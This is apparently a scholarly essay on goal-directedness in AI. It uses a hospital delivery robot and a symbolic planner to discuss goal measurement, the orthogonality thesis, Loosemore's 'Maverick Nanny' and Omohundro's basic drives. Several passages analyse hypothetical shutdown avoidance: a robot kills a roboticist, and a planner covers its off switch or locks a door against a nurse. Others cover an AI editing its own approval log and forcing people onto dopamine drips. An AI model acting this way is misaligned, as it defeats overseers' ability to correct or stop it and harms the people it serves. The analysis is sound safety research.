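Psychologists have studied a similar difference between habits and goal-directed behaviour for more than 50 years. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes habits as automatic but inflexible, while goal-directed behaviour takes more effort and adapts when circumstances change.

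A programmer could make the table robot as adaptable as the planning robot by giving it a row for every situation. If the hospital has 20 doors that may each be open or locked, the table needs more than a million rows, while the planner needs only 20 statements. The two robots would then behave identically whichever doors were locked. Dennett would presumably ascribe the same goal to both. Someone who thinks a goal must be a stored condition would ascribe it only to the planning robot. The robots would still differ in practice, because to send the medicine to another ward, a programmer would have to edit one formula in the planning robot but recompute most of the table.

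### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random.

The measure starts from a utility function $U$ that represents the suspected goal. Even a system that pursues $U$ may do it badly, so we need a prediction for each level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves that much utility on average, so as not to assume anything else about the system. When there is a single decision $D$ in a situation $S$, the predicted probability of option $d$ is

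$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s])}$$

Here $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the system almost always picks the best option. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of the system's actual behaviour $\pi$, with $n$ options, is then

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

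MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth $+1$ and missing it $-1$. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction uses $\beta = \log 2$, which also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Under this prediction, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing scores $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

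We can apply the same calculation to the robots as they leave the pharmacy. Suppose exactly one of the two routes is clear each day, and every robot has a camera that shows which one, although the table robot ignores its camera. Reaching the ward is worth $+1$ and failing is worth $-1$.

| How often the corridor is the clear route | MEG of the table robot | MEG of the rule and planning robots |
|---|---|---|
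| Always | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On 80% of days | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| On half of days | 0 | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On normal days, the robots get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the environment where it is measured. In the bottom row, the table robot gets the maximum score for failing every time because $\beta$ can be negative, so reliably avoiding a goal also raises the score. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

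In a small simulated world, optimal behaviour got a lower score for goal-directedness when the goal was easier to reach. If many kinds of behaviour would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal. The score also depends on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions.

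One of their theorems is especially relevant to systems with readable goals. Suppose the robot's choices affect the patient's recovery only through whether the medicine arrives. Then, as measured by MEG, the robot's behaviour must be at least as directed towards the arrival as towards the recovery, even if its stored goal is "patient recovers". An observer who relied on MEG could easily mistake the means for the end, while an engineer could find the goal by reading the stored formula.

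### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measure like maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, rather than a property of the system itself.

The table robot gives this view some support. The corridor is clear on 80 percent of days, and the robot's score is 0.19 because the model includes what the camera shows. But an analyst could reasonably treat the robot as blind, since its table doesn't use the camera. Always taking the corridor is the best strategy for a blind robot, so its score would rise to 0.69 with no change in its behavior.

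Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how we could tell exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. If there are two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside the system solves the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to recognise a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, since another method might have succeeded, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the limits of their classifiers may explain the result. The tasks also consisted only of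 sorting points into two groups, so it isn't clear that the networks had goals to find.

A goal written in logic avoids some of these problems. The STRIPS formula for pushing a box to place *b* allows any box, while a formula that named a particular box would exclude the others. Rajcic and Søgaard's cheese question therefore has an answer for such a planner, as long as the formula controls what the planner does. But they also raise a problem that logic doesn't remove. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. Similarly, a robot might identify medicine by a barcode. If a pharmacist sticks the barcode on a box of gloves, the robot will deliver the gloves, and we can't tell from its formula whether its goal was to deliver medicine or barcodes.

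Even so, "in the eye of the beholder" overstates the case. A trolley's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the floor or to a moving robot, but once we choose, there is a correct answer. Similarly, two analysts who agree on the variables, the environment and the candidate goal will calculate the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear, but they would prefer to run realistic simulations and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops.

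### Comparing behaviour with an agent's own map

When a robot makes a bad move, an observer may not know whether it lacks the goal or represents its surroundings incorrectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They gave the model text versions of grids between 7 and 15 squares wide and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

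The agent made a smaller share of optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than to the particular layout. It also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key and unlock a door on the way. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

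Arghal and colleagues then trained a network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the agent's internal activations. The reconstructed maps were right about roughly 70 percent of the squares and usually put the agent and the goal close to their real positions. The researchers worked out the best moves on each map and compared them with what the agent did. On average, about 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many of the agent's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from weak pursuit of the goal.

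Some of these matches are probably luck, since two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. In most conditions, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed map, which is surprising if it was using that map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe's single best guess loses information about the agent's uncertainty. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as optimal. When they altered activations in single layers at the positions where they had read the map, the agent's behaviour didn't change, and they leave open whether the map causes the moves.

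An engineer needs no probe to make the same comparison for the planning robot. If the robot takes a long detour, she can check its map and may find that it still lists the courtyard gate as locked. She can then correct the entry and see whether the route changes, a causal test that remains difficult to run on the language model. Without the map, she might have concluded from the detour that the robot had some other goal, so a readable goal is of limited use if nobody can read the beliefs that go with it. This is a problem for hybrid systems, where the goal "medicine at ward" may be readable while the route is chosen by a language model whose map is not.

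### Lacking feelings about a goal

If Haugeland's remark means that a planner has no feelings about its goal, it is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that the planner has no goal. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing about the medicine she is carrying, but she will still go through the courtyard to deliver it if the corridor is blocked. Feelings can also occur without a goal. Someone watching a recording of last night's match may desperately hope that their team wins, though the result is already settled.

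A defender of Haugeland could reply that the nurse would be ashamed tomorrow if she lost the medicine tonight. Things matter to her even when she is too tired to feel it, while nothing ever matters to the robot. This difference is real, and it may affect whether the robot deserves thanks or whether anyone wrongs it by cancelling its delivery. But the robot can find the courtyard without having anything at stake.

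If the nurse passes a patient who is choking, she will put the medicine down and help. The robot will drive past because none of its goals concerns choking patients, though it is easy to blame its lack of feeling. A designer could make it stop by adding a goal of calling for help, without giving it any sympathy. Likewise, if a thief changed the robot's goal to "medicine in the loading bay", a guard who wanted to stop it would have to lock the courtyard as well as the corridor, even though the robot wouldn't mind being caught.

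## Whether motivation can be separated from capability

A thief can redirect a robot to the loading bay by finding and changing the formula that states its goal, without knowing how the robot drives or plans. If this works for machines in general, then we can't infer a machine's goals from its competence, and designers can't expect good engineering to produce good goals.

### Swapping the goal

Many planners read two files, following a convention of PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The domain file describes the available actions. The problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Suppose the hospital robot's domain file contains *drive*, *pick_up* and *put_down*, and that the robot can drive directly between the dock, the pharmacy, the ward and an incinerator for clinical waste. It starts at the dock, and the only box of insulin is in the pharmacy. An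 intruder then edits the goal in the problem file:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Insulin at ward | Insulin at incinerator |
| Plan | Drive to pharmacy, pick up insulin, drive to ward, put it down | Drive to pharmacy, pick up insulin, drive to incinerator, put it down |
| Situations the planner rules out first | 8 | 8 |

The bottom row assumes a breadth-first search, which tries every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. Within three steps, the insulin can only be in the pharmacy or in the gripper, and the robot can be at any of four places. The planner therefore rules out the same eight situations for either goal, using the same map, operators and search procedure. The incinerator or the ward would take longer to reach if it were farther away.

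We can also keep the robot's goal of having the insulin on the ward and delete *pick_up* from the domain file. The planner then reports that there is no plan.

The swap is easy because the goal is a separate statement, but not every agent program has one. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues write in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that agent programming frameworks had concentrated on plans, or "goals-to-do", and neglected the end states, or "goals-to-be". Their language, GOAL, includes explicit statements of end states. The difference matters if the insulin is already on the ward and the intruder wants it gone. A robot with only the Jason delivery plan has no plan that this goal would trigger. A planner can work out that the robot should drive to the ward and pick up the box, although nobody wrote *pick_up* for that purpose.

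The hospital could add a precondition to *put_down* that lets the robot leave an item only where a pharmacist has authorised it. The planner would then find no plan for burning the insulin. But this puts some of the hospital's wishes into the file that describes what the robot can do, so how cleanly the two files separate motivation from capability is up to the designer.

### Ability, opportunity and goals in KARO

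The KARO logic (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities) makes a similar separation. Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer set out the basic version of the logic, without any motives, in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*. An ability is internal to the agent, while an opportunity depends on the agent's circumstances. A lion in a secure cage is able to eat a zebra but never has the opportunity, so ability does not in general imply opportunity in their logic.

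An agent also needs to know what is possible for it. Let $A\alpha$ mean that the agent is able to do $\alpha$, let $\langle\text{do}(\alpha)\rangle\varphi$ mean that it has the opportunity to do $\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ will result, and let $K$ mean that it knows something. Then

$$\text{Can}(\alpha,\varphi) = K\big(\langle\text{do}(\alpha)\rangle\varphi \wedge A\alpha\big)$$

This definition doesn't mention wanting $\varphi$. The robot can burn the insulin in this sense even while its goal is to deliver it.

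Van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek, in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, add motives, starting with wishes. They assume that every agent has some fundamental motive, and suggest that an assistant program could simply take its user's. A goal is a wish that meets three further conditions:

$$\text{Goal}\,\varphi = W\varphi \wedge \neg\varphi \wedge \Diamond\varphi \wedge C\varphi$$

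The agent wishes for $\varphi$, $\varphi$ isn't yet true, the agent can bring $\varphi$ about by some sequence of actions (the meaning of $\Diamond$ here), and the agent has selected $\varphi$.

"Can" and "goal" obey different rules. Suppose the robot knows that delivering the last box of insulin will leave the pharmacy empty. If it can deliver the box, it follows in KARO that it can empty the pharmacy. But the corresponding inference about goals fails:

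$$K(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (\text{Goal}\,\varphi \rightarrow \text{Goal}\,\psi)$$

The robot may have the goal of delivering the box and know that this will empty the pharmacy, yet not have the goal of emptying the pharmacy, because it never selected that goal. It is still capable of emptying the pharmacy for someone who does want that. So an agent's capabilities include the known side effects of its actions, but its goals need not include them.

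However, the separation is complete in only one direction. KARO can describe what an agent can do without mentioning its goals, but its definition of a goal includes $\Diamond\varphi$, which depends on capability. If the pharmacy is locked all night and there is no other supply, the robot still wishes to deliver insulin tonight but no longer has that goal. *BDI Logics*, a 2015 handbook chapter, gives a simplified version in which an agent has a possible intention when it can achieve a result by some action and knows that the result is one of its goals. If the hospital program that proved an injection would work had also controlled a syringe, it would have met the first condition but not the second.

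Van Linder and colleagues count moral capacities among an agent's abilities, along with physical and mental ones. By that definition, a nurse who could never bring herself to poison a patient arguably lacks the ability to do it. Part of what we would normally call her motivation then counts as capability, much as the robot's authorisation rule does.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which covers all possible agents rather than particular designs like the planner and KARO. It states that, in principle, an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "final goal" Bostrom means a terminal goal, and by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Under this thesis, a superintelligent machine could have counting the grains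 of sand on an island as its only final goal.

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A machine that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that they are equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose.

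Hume's view of motivation supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If beliefs alone never move anyone to act, a machine can't acquire a motive just by learning more. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never form those beliefs.

A moral realist might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that happiness is worth pursuing and counting sand is not, and would change its goal accordingly. Bostrom replies that this discovery may require some faculty other than skill at planning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. This reply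 makes the thesis easier to defend but narrower, because someone who means more than planning skill by "intelligence" could accept the thesis and still expect a truly wise machine to be good.

The planner is a small working example of the thesis. We can change its goal without changing its competence, or run it on a faster computer without changing its goal. This refutes the claim that skill at planning requires decent goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude from the thesis that beneficial goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, and the planner supports this conclusion if getting smarter means searching better. But the planner never evaluates whether its goal is worth pursuing, so it isn't evidence about what a machine that did would conclude.

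### How goals and knowledge become entangled

Planners for large problems usually rely on a heuristic, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal, to decide what to examine first. Suppose the pharmacy is in the middle of a long corridor, with the ward ten rooms to the east and the incinerator ten rooms to the west. A programmer has written the heuristic "try rooms closer to the ward first". Once the robot is holding the insulin, its planner reaches the ward after examining 11 rooms, including the pharmacy. If an intruder changes the goal to the incinerator but leaves the heuristic alone, the planner examines every room to the east before it tries the west, for a total of 21 rooms. In a much larger building, it might run out of time. Many planners avoid this by calculating a new heuristic from each goal, so they would examine 11 rooms in either case.

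The planner's language also limits its goals, which can vary freely only within a vocabulary that somebody chose with particular tasks in mind. The robot's three operators cover only where things are and what the gripper is doing. Nobody could give the robot the goal of making a patient suffer or making her comfortable, because the language has no terms for suffering or comfort. Someone would first have to add those terms and describe how the robot's actions affect patients, which would give the robot new knowledge as well as a new goal. A simple goal test also can't express "never pass through the isolation room", because it checks only the final situation.

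Goals can also influence what a system learns. Bostrom notes that the usefulness of knowledge depends on an agent's goals and situation, and that an agent may prefer to know less if knowledge uses up resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A hospital robot that maps only the places it needs for its errands might know every door between the pharmacy and the ward but nothing about the basement. If the incinerator is in the basement, the robot can't burn the insulin in KARO's sense, because it doesn't know how.

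None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, since a robot could have a complete map of the basement and no goal that requires it. But in robots that learn on the job, we should expect goals and capabilities to be correlated. For example, a thief who wants a robot to burn insulin would do better to steal one that has been collecting clinical waste, because it would have already learned some of what the task requires.

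### Yudkowsky's smiley faces and Hibbard's reply

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore raises a more fundamental objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), where he argues that a highly intelligent machine couldn't coherently keep pursuing a goal that its makers had disowned. He developed the argument partly in response to a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which he quotes at length.

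Yudkowsky imagined a neural network trained to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If a superintelligent machine used this network to define its goal, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Its programmers would have had no warning, because the machine would have appeared to work properly until it was powerful enough to make the pictures.

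Hibbard replied in 2006 that the machine in this story would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

In 2011, Yudkowsky replied that even a million training examples wouldn't guarantee that the network excluded every possible tiny smiley face. If it did exclude them, he argued, the machine would instead make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed. He also thought that people who shared Hibbard's reaction were imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its own code and overrules the foolish parts.

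Hibbard's reply assumes that the machine uses the same judgement to recognise faces and to score outcomes, but the two judgements could be separate. If a box of gloves carries a medicine barcode, the hospital robot's camera might recognise the gloves while its goal test reads only the barcode. The goal test would then succeed even though the robot had identified the contents as gloves.

Loosemore thinks a machine could correct such a mistake without a ghost if its programmers added "checking code" that compares its motives with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had thought this an excellent idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first.

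### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore thinks these scenarios seem plausible only because people assume a particular design, which he calls the Canonical Logical AI. It has symbols that stand for things in the world, rules for combining them into statements, a degree of truth for each statement, and truth-preserving procedures for deriving new statements. Each symbol has a reasonably clear meaning and no hidden machinery that would make combinations of symbols unpredictable. The system can use a neural network for vision, as long as its core is logical.

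A separate motivation and goal management module directs the system's behaviour. It contains goal statements in the same form as the system's other statements, a procedure for breaking goals into subgoals, and a utility function that scores possible states of the world. The system seeks to maximise expected utility. Loosemore traces this module back to Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis, so the hospital robot's planner is distantly related to it but much simpler.

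The "Maverick Nanny" of his title is a machine of this kind with the goal of maximising human happiness. It concludes that the best plan is to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. Loosemore argues roughly as follows:

1. The nanny's makers tell it that the drip is not what they intended, and that its plan must be the result of an error in its design.
2. The nanny is intelligent enough to understand them. It also knows that its reasoning can go wrong.
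3. A coherent reasoner in this position would take seriously the possibility that its plan is a mistake.
4. The nanny goes ahead anyway, so it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question.
5. No coherent, intelligent system could treat its conclusions this way while knowing that it is fallible.

Loosemore calls the attitude in the fourth step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A system can follow this doctrine and still use probabilities. It might be only 80 percent confident in a conclusion, but once it has reached that figure, it does not check whether its reasoning has produced an absurd result.

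He gives several reasons why the nanny would know better. Some of its abstract symbols have no clear meaning in the world. New information may overturn its current beliefs, and its probabilities may be wrong. Its engineers may still be revising its reasoning methods. It also has to cut long searches short, so its conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop.

Loosemore expects a machine with such a contradiction in its design to notice and repair it. The machine would turn itself into what he calls a Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Its motives would depend on a lot of context rather than a single goal statement, and it would make its checking code as secure as it could. He concludes that even a badly designed logical AI would never become a Maverick Nanny.

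### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

Loosemore's critics reply that the nanny can doubt all its beliefs without doubting its goal. If the hospital robot believes "the insulin is in the pharmacy", an empty shelf there would be evidence against that belief. Its goal "insulin at incinerator" isn't a claim about where the insulin is, so no observation can show that it is false. The robot can be wrong about how to achieve the goal or whether it has done so, but these are mistaken beliefs.

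Fallibility may even make a system pursue its goal more thoroughly. Bostrom imagines an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it keeps testing them as long as it has nothing better to do. Similarly, a robot that knew its sensors were unreliable might go back to the incinerator to check that the insulin had burned.

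An agent can also act on a conclusion that might be wrong without contradicting itself. A nurse who gives an injection knows that doctors sometimes prescribe the wrong drug. She checks the label, asks a colleague if something looks odd, and then gives the injection. The possibility of error gives her a reason to check, but what she checks for depends on her goal. She wants the patient to recover, so she checks whether the drug will help.

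The second reply is that a system can know what its makers meant without pursuing it. Suppose we add a true statement to the robot's knowledge base: "The hospital meant the insulin to go to the ward." Neither the operators' preconditions nor the goal test refers to what the hospital meant, so the planner returns the same four steps to the incinerator. A more intelligent machine could learn much more about its makers' intentions, and could predict exactly how they would protest, without changing its plan.

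Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm describe a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. Loosemore cites their description and treats the genie's literalness as a clear statement of the doctrine. But a genie can follow its rules literally and still revise any belief about the world, including beliefs about its own reasoning, so the doctrine describes their genie poorly.

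Loosemore's prediction of self-repair has a similar gap. A system that stores the statement "my design is inconsistent" won't change its design unless something connects that statement to action, just as the hospital program's proof didn't lead to an injection.

A defender of Loosemore could argue, more practically, that a machine which misread an instruction as badly as the nanny does would presumably misread many other things, and people could easily outwit it. This is persuasive if the nanny's mistake comes from poor understanding in general, but much less so if only the goal is wrong, because the intruder's edit didn't make the robot any worse at opening doors or finding a route.

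### When the makers' objections should count

Loosemore's argument is much stronger if the goal itself refers to what the makers intended. Suppose the robot's goal is "the insulin is where the hospital intends it to be", and it believes the hospital intends the incinerator because a clerk typed the wrong code. A nurse's protest is then evidence about what the goal requires. If the robot ignored her, it would be pursuing its own goal badly, and all of Loosemore's reasons for self-doubt would apply.

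His argument also applies to subgoals. If the nanny adopted the drip only as a means to happiness, and people on the drip aren't happy, it should drop the drip. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the word "happiness" in the nanny's goal refers to:

| What the nanny is trying to bring about | Effect of people's protests |
|---|---|
| High dopamine levels | None, unless the protests interfere with the drip |
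| Happiness, as people understand it | Evidence that the plan is wrong |
| Whatever its makers intended | Evidence that the plan is wrong |
| Its makers saying that they are satisfied | A problem to solve, perhaps by changing the makers |

Loosemore seems to assume the second or third of these goals, while the scenarios he criticises involve something closer to the first or fourth. He is right that a machine with the second goal would be mistaken to force people onto the drip. But he doesn't show that a machine with the first goal would be making a mistake by its own standards, and its intelligence would not turn the first goal into the second. A designer would have to specify that what people say counts as evidence about what "happiness" means.

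Loosemore is also right that minds don't need a separate goal module. He counted about seven billion working examples of swarm relaxation, all human, and no general-purpose logical AI. The general-purpose systems built since then aren't canonical logical AIs either. A language model has no goal file that an intruder could edit, and training that changes what it pursues may also change what it knows or can do. The planner's clean separation of goals from capability is therefore weak evidence about such systems. Their goals still might not be good, since many people have done terrible things while understanding that others objected.

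The answer to his question about the rewired programmers depends on where the designer puts the check. Suppose the hospital wants a pharmacist to approve everything the robot does, and the robot can edit the approval log. If "the log shows approval" is one of the robot's goals, the planner may achieve it by editing the log. If approval is a precondition of every action, the robot needs a pharmacist's approval to edit the log too. Yudkowsky's example is of the first kind, and Loosemore has the second in mind. The second is safer, but only if the programmer attaches the precondition to every operator and the robot checks with the pharmacist rather than the log. Otherwise, the robot could approve its own actions.

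## Whether a symbolic planner acquires instrumental goals

A robot that edits its own approval log is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. In a weak sense, every planner does this when it derives a subgoal, such as "holding medicine" for a delivery. This isn't alarming, since the subgoal lasts only as long as the errand. Convergent instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, are more worrying because they would help with almost any errand. A robot might therefore come into conflict with the staff over being switched off, whatever they had asked it to do.

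The same procedure derives both kinds of subgoal, and a single plan may not be enough to tell them apart, but changing the goal usually shows which is which. If the robot has to fetch a blanket instead of medicine, "holding medicine" disappears from the plan, but "battery charged" remains.

The computer scientist Robert Wilensky described an early symbolic counterpart to instrumental goals in his 1983 book *Planning and Understanding*. His planners had meta-goals, such as not wasting resources, which applied whatever ordinary goals they were pursuing. If our robot needed two packages from the pharmacy, this meta-goal would favour one trip over two. Wilensky wrote the meta-goals into the design, but the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom later argued that a capable system would develop similar goals without being given them.

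### Landmarks

Planning researchers have an exact term for something a plan can't do without. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, define a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan that solves the task. Let $I$ be the initial state, $G$ the goal, and $\text{Result}(I, P)$ the state after the robot carries out the sequence of actions $P$. Then $L$ is a landmark if, for every sequence $\langle a_1, \ldots, a_n \rangle$ that ends in a state where $G$ holds,

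$$L \in \text{Result}(I, \langle a_1, \ldots, a_i \rangle) \quad \text{for some } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n$$

"Robot at pharmacy", "holding medicine" and "robot at ward" are all landmarks of the medicine delivery. "Robot in corridor" isn't one if the robot could go through the courtyard instead. But if those are the only two routes, every plan puts the robot in the corridor or the courtyard. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) calls a set of facts a disjunctive landmark when at least one of them must come true in every plan.

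Landmarks are mainly a way to make planners faster. According to *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022), they were introduced in 2001 as a way to set subgoals. Hoffmann and colleagues used them to break tasks into smaller ones for existing planners. Across eight kinds of problem, two versions of the FF planner consistently became faster, sometimes dramatically, while another planner improved in about half. The plans were usually slightly longer. Researchers still build on the idea, for example in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025).

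Deciding whether a fact is a landmark can be as hard as planning (both are PSPACE-complete), so in practice planners rely on approximations. But the definition of a landmark gives "instrumentally necessary" a precise meaning for a single task. We can call a fact convergent if it is a landmark of many tasks. Convergence in this sense is often harmless. For example, "robot at pharmacy" is a landmark of every task that involves fetching something from the pharmacy.

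The definition of a landmark is also stricter than the usual idea of an instrumental goal. A spare battery could make a delivery more likely to succeed without being necessary for it, so "has spare battery" would not be a landmark.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, warned that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design. He used "drives" for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so his drives differ from the Mars rover's, which a programmer installed. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). For self-protection, it runs roughly as follows:

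1. The robot does whatever leads to the highest expected utility, and its utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players.
2. If someone unplugs the robot, it can't win any more games.
3. The robot can foresee this and can do something to prevent it.
4. Nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.
5. Therefore the robot will try to prevent anyone from unplugging it.

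Omohundro extended this reasoning to a case in which the robot kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. He argued similarly that the robot would seek money for chess books and tutors, acquire more computing power, and improve its own search algorithms. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument about the off switch, though many adults still disputed it.

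Bostrom (2012) argues more generally that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. They include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake would often care about it "instrumentally to some degree", as Clark (2026) quotes Bostrom in *The Veto Variable*.

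The second claim does not automatically follow from the first. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Omohundro's fourth premise rules out such competing values. His first premise is also strong. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies a key assumption of his, that AIs will re-express their goals as a utility function. A basic STRIPS planner has no utility function and accepts any plan that passes its goal test.

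### A nurse at the switch

To test these arguments, suppose the hospital robot starts at the dock and can drive directly between any two places. It has the usual operators *drive*, *pick_up* and *put_down*, and we add a fourth, *cover_switch*, which works only at the dock and makes "switch covered" true.

So far, no goal or precondition mentions the robot's off switch. People on the ward may be able to see the switch, but nothing in the planner's model ever cuts the power. Covering the switch would only make a plan longer, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will never do it. A faster computer would find the same plan sooner.

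*The Fantasies Around "Basic AI Drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers defined, so extra computing power can't lead it to strategies outside that space. The post concedes that a program with a wider search space might well find the tactics Omohundro describes. For example, if someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised if it killed its opponent. The objection holds for chess programs, but Omohundro was writing about a robot that knows about roboticists and plugs.

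Now suppose a nurse switches the robot off after its third step unless the switch is covered. The programmer can represent this by making "robot on" a precondition of every operator and having the third step of any plan delete it if the switch is uncovered. The shortest plans are then as follows:

| Task | Steps without the nurse | Steps with the nurse | Covers the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take insulin from the pharmacy to the ward | 4 | 5 | Yes |
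| Take insulin from the pharmacy to the incinerator | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Take a blanket from the laundry to the ward | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Be at the ward, holding the insulin | 3 | 3 | No |
| Pick up the insulin | 2 | 2 | No |

In the first three tasks, the robot covers the switch before it leaves the dock. A longer plan could have it leave and come back, but it would still have to cover the switch by the third step. "Switch covered" is therefore a landmark of all three tasks, both when the robot is helping a patient and when it is burning her medicine. Nobody gave the robot a goal of staying on, and it has no general preference for doing so. In the fourth task, it lets the nurse switch it off because it is already at the ward with the insulin, which satisfies the goal test.

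This supports Omohundro's reasoning, but only given a particular model and a long enough task. A maintenance goal such as "there is always insulin on the ward" makes the problem harder because it has no last step, so the robot will have some reason to stop the nurse however late she comes.

The hospital might respond by requiring the switch to stay uncovered. Adding "switch uncovered" to the goal is not enough. If the robot can also remove the cover, it could cover the switch, deliver the insulin, return to the dock and uncover the switch again. The requirement has to apply at every step. The planner then reports that the four-step tasks have no plan, while it still solves the two shorter ones. (Strictly, every fact is now a landmark of the four-step tasks, since no plan exists that could leave one out. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their definition makes sense only for solvable tasks.)

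A report of "no plan" is useful to the hospital because it shows, before the robot moves, that the delivery is incompatible with the nurse's routine. The staff can then ask her to wait, or they can carry the insulin themselves.

But the requirement excludes only the tactic it names. If the robot could also lock the corridor door from the dock to keep the nurse out, the planner would choose that instead. When both tactics are available, neither "switch covered" nor "door locked" is a landmark, but "switch covered or door locked" is a disjunctive landmark. Once the hospital forbids the cover, "door locked" becomes a landmark. The hospital would have to forbid every tactic in the model that stops the nurse, and each new operator might add another.

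### Theorems about resources and power

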